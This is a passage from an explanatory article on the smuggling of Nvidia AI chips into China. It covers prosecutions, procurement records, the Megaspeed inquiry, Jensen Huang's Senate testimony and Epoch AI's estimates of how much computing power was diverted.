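Huawei's products can also give a misleading picture of what Chinese factories can do. In 2024 a laboratory found that TSMC had made some of their components despite US controls, according to a Washington Post report that The Peninsula reprinted without a byline as *Export controls failed to keep cutting-edge AI chips from China’s Huawei* (2024). Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since 2020. Even if that is true, Huawei could have obtained the components through another company, and the Post's sources said it had.

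China's own manufacturing has nevertheless improved. In 2023 its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, made a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone by using older lithography machines in repeated passes instead of the most advanced ones. TechInsights has since analyzed a newer SMIC process that comes closer to the 5-nanometer generation. Because these are phone processors, they are weak evidence of how many large AI chips SMIC can make.

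The effect of allowing Nvidia's sales to China depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 shipped to China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. If Huawei has unsold chips, the H200 may take a sale from it. The supply estimates suggest that capacity was the tighter limit in early 2026.

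Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. A shortage of American chips gives Chinese developers a reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, and they may not return to Nvidia's CUDA afterward. Selling them Nvidia chips could slow that shift, but only if Beijing allowed the purchases. The H200 freeze showed that Beijing might block them even for a chip far better than the H20.

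## Court cases and procurement records: Nvidia chips reaching China

While Nvidia's licensed H200 sales stalled in early 2026, Chinese buyers still got its chips in other ways. Much of this trade resembles the Winninc-AOOK network that Northrop described in 2023. Intermediaries place the orders, new companies appear, and manufacturers often lose track of a chip after the first sale. Other reporters and US prosecutors investigated the AI chip trade. Unlike the basic chips in Northrop's story, an advanced Nvidia chip needs a license to enter China, so a smuggler has to deceive someone before the goods leave.

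### Three cases

The Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. It announced the Super Micro case in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The third case comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in November 2025, seven months before the Journal hired Northrop. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* summarizes that investigation.

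| Case | Evidence | Quantity | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Court filings and plea agreement | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or attempted | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro | Indictment | About $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | One defendant pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty, one was a fugitive when charged |
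| Indonesian data center | Journalists' sources | About 2,300 Blackwell chips, for about $100 million | Lawful, according to lawyers who spoke to the Journal |

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in the Gatekeeper case in October 2025. Eliot Chen reconstructed Hsu's chip purchases from court records for The Wire China in March 2026. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from Lenovo, which sells data center equipment built around Nvidia's products. He told Lenovo that the first order was for an American customer, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He named an AI company in Thailand as the customer for a $55.6 million order, but the actual customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics firm.

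One individual owns Fortune Global on paper. Chen found that its website was set up with an email address from Shengda, a mainland logistics company, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Northrop had used similar clues to connect the Shenzhen traders.

BIS agents intercepted part of the larger order in February 2025. Prosecutors say the ring then used warehouses around New York, where workers directed by Fanyue Gong disguised the chips before export. After a tip, agents removed the chips from one warehouse in May. Benlin Yuan, who helps run the US arm of a Beijing data center company, allegedly organized a team to inspect the chips so the smugglers could buy them back. Gong and Yuan deny the charges.

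The $160 million includes chips that never reached China. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, the plea agreement indicates that 1,776 of Hao Global's chips arrived there, about a quarter of what Hsu had agreed to buy.

Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Chen that Nvidia is not to blame if a server builder neglects its checks, but asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully.

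In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. They say the servers then went to China in unmarked boxes, and that the group displayed non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors from Super Micro and the Commerce Department.

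Ting-Wei Sun, a broker charged with them, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw still faces trial, which has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the intermediary bought. The indictment alleges that most of it went to China, but gives a value, $510 million, only for shipments between late April and mid-May 2025.

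*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes allegations that three people used fake customers in Thailand to try to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

### Why the Indonesian deal was lawful

Nvidia sold the Blackwell chips in the Indonesian case to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent, a stake too small on its own to trigger BIS's affiliates rule. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which had already secured a customer for them, the Shanghai AI startup INF Tech.

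According to PC Gamer's summary, the servers went to China. But shipping Blackwell chips there without a license would have been illegal, so the lawyers' opinion makes sense only if the servers stayed outside China and INF rented them over the internet, which the controls did not yet restrict. INF told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

A rented chip is as useful for training a model as a smuggled one. But a foreign operator can cut off a customer, and the US government can put conditions on the operator's next purchase. The government has no similar control over a server smuggled into China. The remote access rule of November 2026 uses the government's leverage over foreign operators. A similar deal would now need a license, since 2,300 Blackwell chips are well over the rule's threshold.

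### What Chinese buyers' records show

Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases, so reporters can also look for the final buyers of Nvidia chips in procurement records. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne, draws on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a little-known Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. It also signed five contracts that year to rent Nvidia computing power from Chinese companies.

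A longer version of the Reuters story, *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), reports that Beihang University, also blacklisted, bought four A800s in April. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), Yang's CNN investigation, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026), found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, two of them within the previous few months.

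These records are better evidence that listed universities can find restricted chips than that anyone smuggled the chips into China, because they contain little information about where a chip came from. An A800 might date from before the October 2023 rules, and an H200 might have come from a buyer with a license. Even so, supplying either chip to a listed university requires a license that BIS normally denies.

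The purchases are far too small to train a leading AI model. Lennart Heim, now an independent analyst, told Chen that research institutes and military users generally run simulations on smaller clusters, which may need only a modest number of chips. One institute at Northwestern Polytechnical rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

In a July 2026 article in The Wire China, Noah Berman compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records in WireScreen, the database Northrop had used. At least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List or linked to the military, including a unit of the People's Liberation Army. The average contract was worth about $250,000.

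A winning bid does not prove delivery, and many of the records do not show whether the goods included Nvidia products. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or chips matching their specifications. Partners can legally sell some less powerful Nvidia products to listed universities. One partner with military contracts told Berman that none of those contracts involved Nvidia products. Nvidia said companies are free to join its network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us."

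Berman also found new companies with ties to blacklisted ones. Changkuai, an Nvidia partner that says it was founded in 2023, has a website permit number registered to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List since 2019. Northrop had used the same kind of clue. Berman's evidence suggests a link between the two companies, but does not show that Hygon received Nvidia chips through Changkuai.

### Megaspeed and the Senate inquiry

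The largest unresolved case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other roughly 50,000 are. Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

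In a joint statement on November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges. Singapore's police found no offense, though inquiries there continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has announced an audit of its inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

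On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. It was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Computer makers buy the chips, build servers and sell them to data centers or cloud companies.

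In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed technology to help detect it, created the post of chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls. Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

This defense is convincing for the Gatekeeper chips, which Hsu bought from Lenovo, but weaker for Megaspeed, which Nvidia dealt with directly and whose data centers its staff visited. Huang said suspicions arose when Megaspeed would not let the staff look into some boxes. According to NPR, he learned of the US investigation in 2024, while *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he became aware of possible diversion in 2025. If both are right,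 Nvidia kept treating Megaspeed as a customer for months after Huang learned of the investigation.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors with earlier statements that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that he had believed the statements (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee plans to demand that Nvidia preserve its records. It has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

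### How much computing power gets through?

Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Each Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

Epoch used two methods. The first started with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for exaggerated claims and undetected smuggling, giving a central estimate of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of gray-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, giving about 700,000. Reporters can find these sellers because trading such chips is not illegal in China. The published figure combines the two sets of simulations.

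Undetected smuggling is the largest uncertainty in the first method. Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion had been detected, with a central guess of 25 percent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases also account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total, and no court has established the quantity in either.

CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It based the estimate on press reports and 132 online listings for controlled chips. Epoch's figure for that year is similar, but Epoch took part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

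Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips, although trade records can disagree for other reasons.

Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. With Epoch's central smuggling estimate added, smuggled chips make up about 35 percent of the computing power inside China, with a range of roughly 20 to 57 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch's central smuggling estimate is about 24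 percent of it.

The United States still has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch found in October 2026, using customs and production data, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggled chips were roughly 3 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Even if the Chinese figure leaves them all out, adding them would still leave the United States with more than five times as much as China, rather than about seven. Huawei cannot close the gap soon, since Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

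Prosecutions and seizures can't establish the total number of chips smuggled into China. Seizures include only chips that did not reach their buyers. The Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, but that number depends on how hard investigators look as well as how much smuggling there is. Most cases take years to build, so the most recent shipments are the least likely to appear in court. Congress has given BIS another $44 million for enforcement, Gerut reports, which could produce more cases even if smuggling falls.

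Smuggling on this scale does not by itself show that the controls fail, because judging them requires knowing how much computing power China would have bought without them, which nobody can observe. The controls also put buyers of smuggled chips at a disadvantage. Epoch notes that these chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia refuses to repair or support them.

Nvidia calls data centers built from smuggled products a "nonstarter," but that may be too confident. Reuters reported in early 2026, citing one unnamed US official, that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. Heim doubted that schemes like Gatekeeper could supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading developer needs in one place. He also thought trying to stop every shipment would cost the government more than it was worth.
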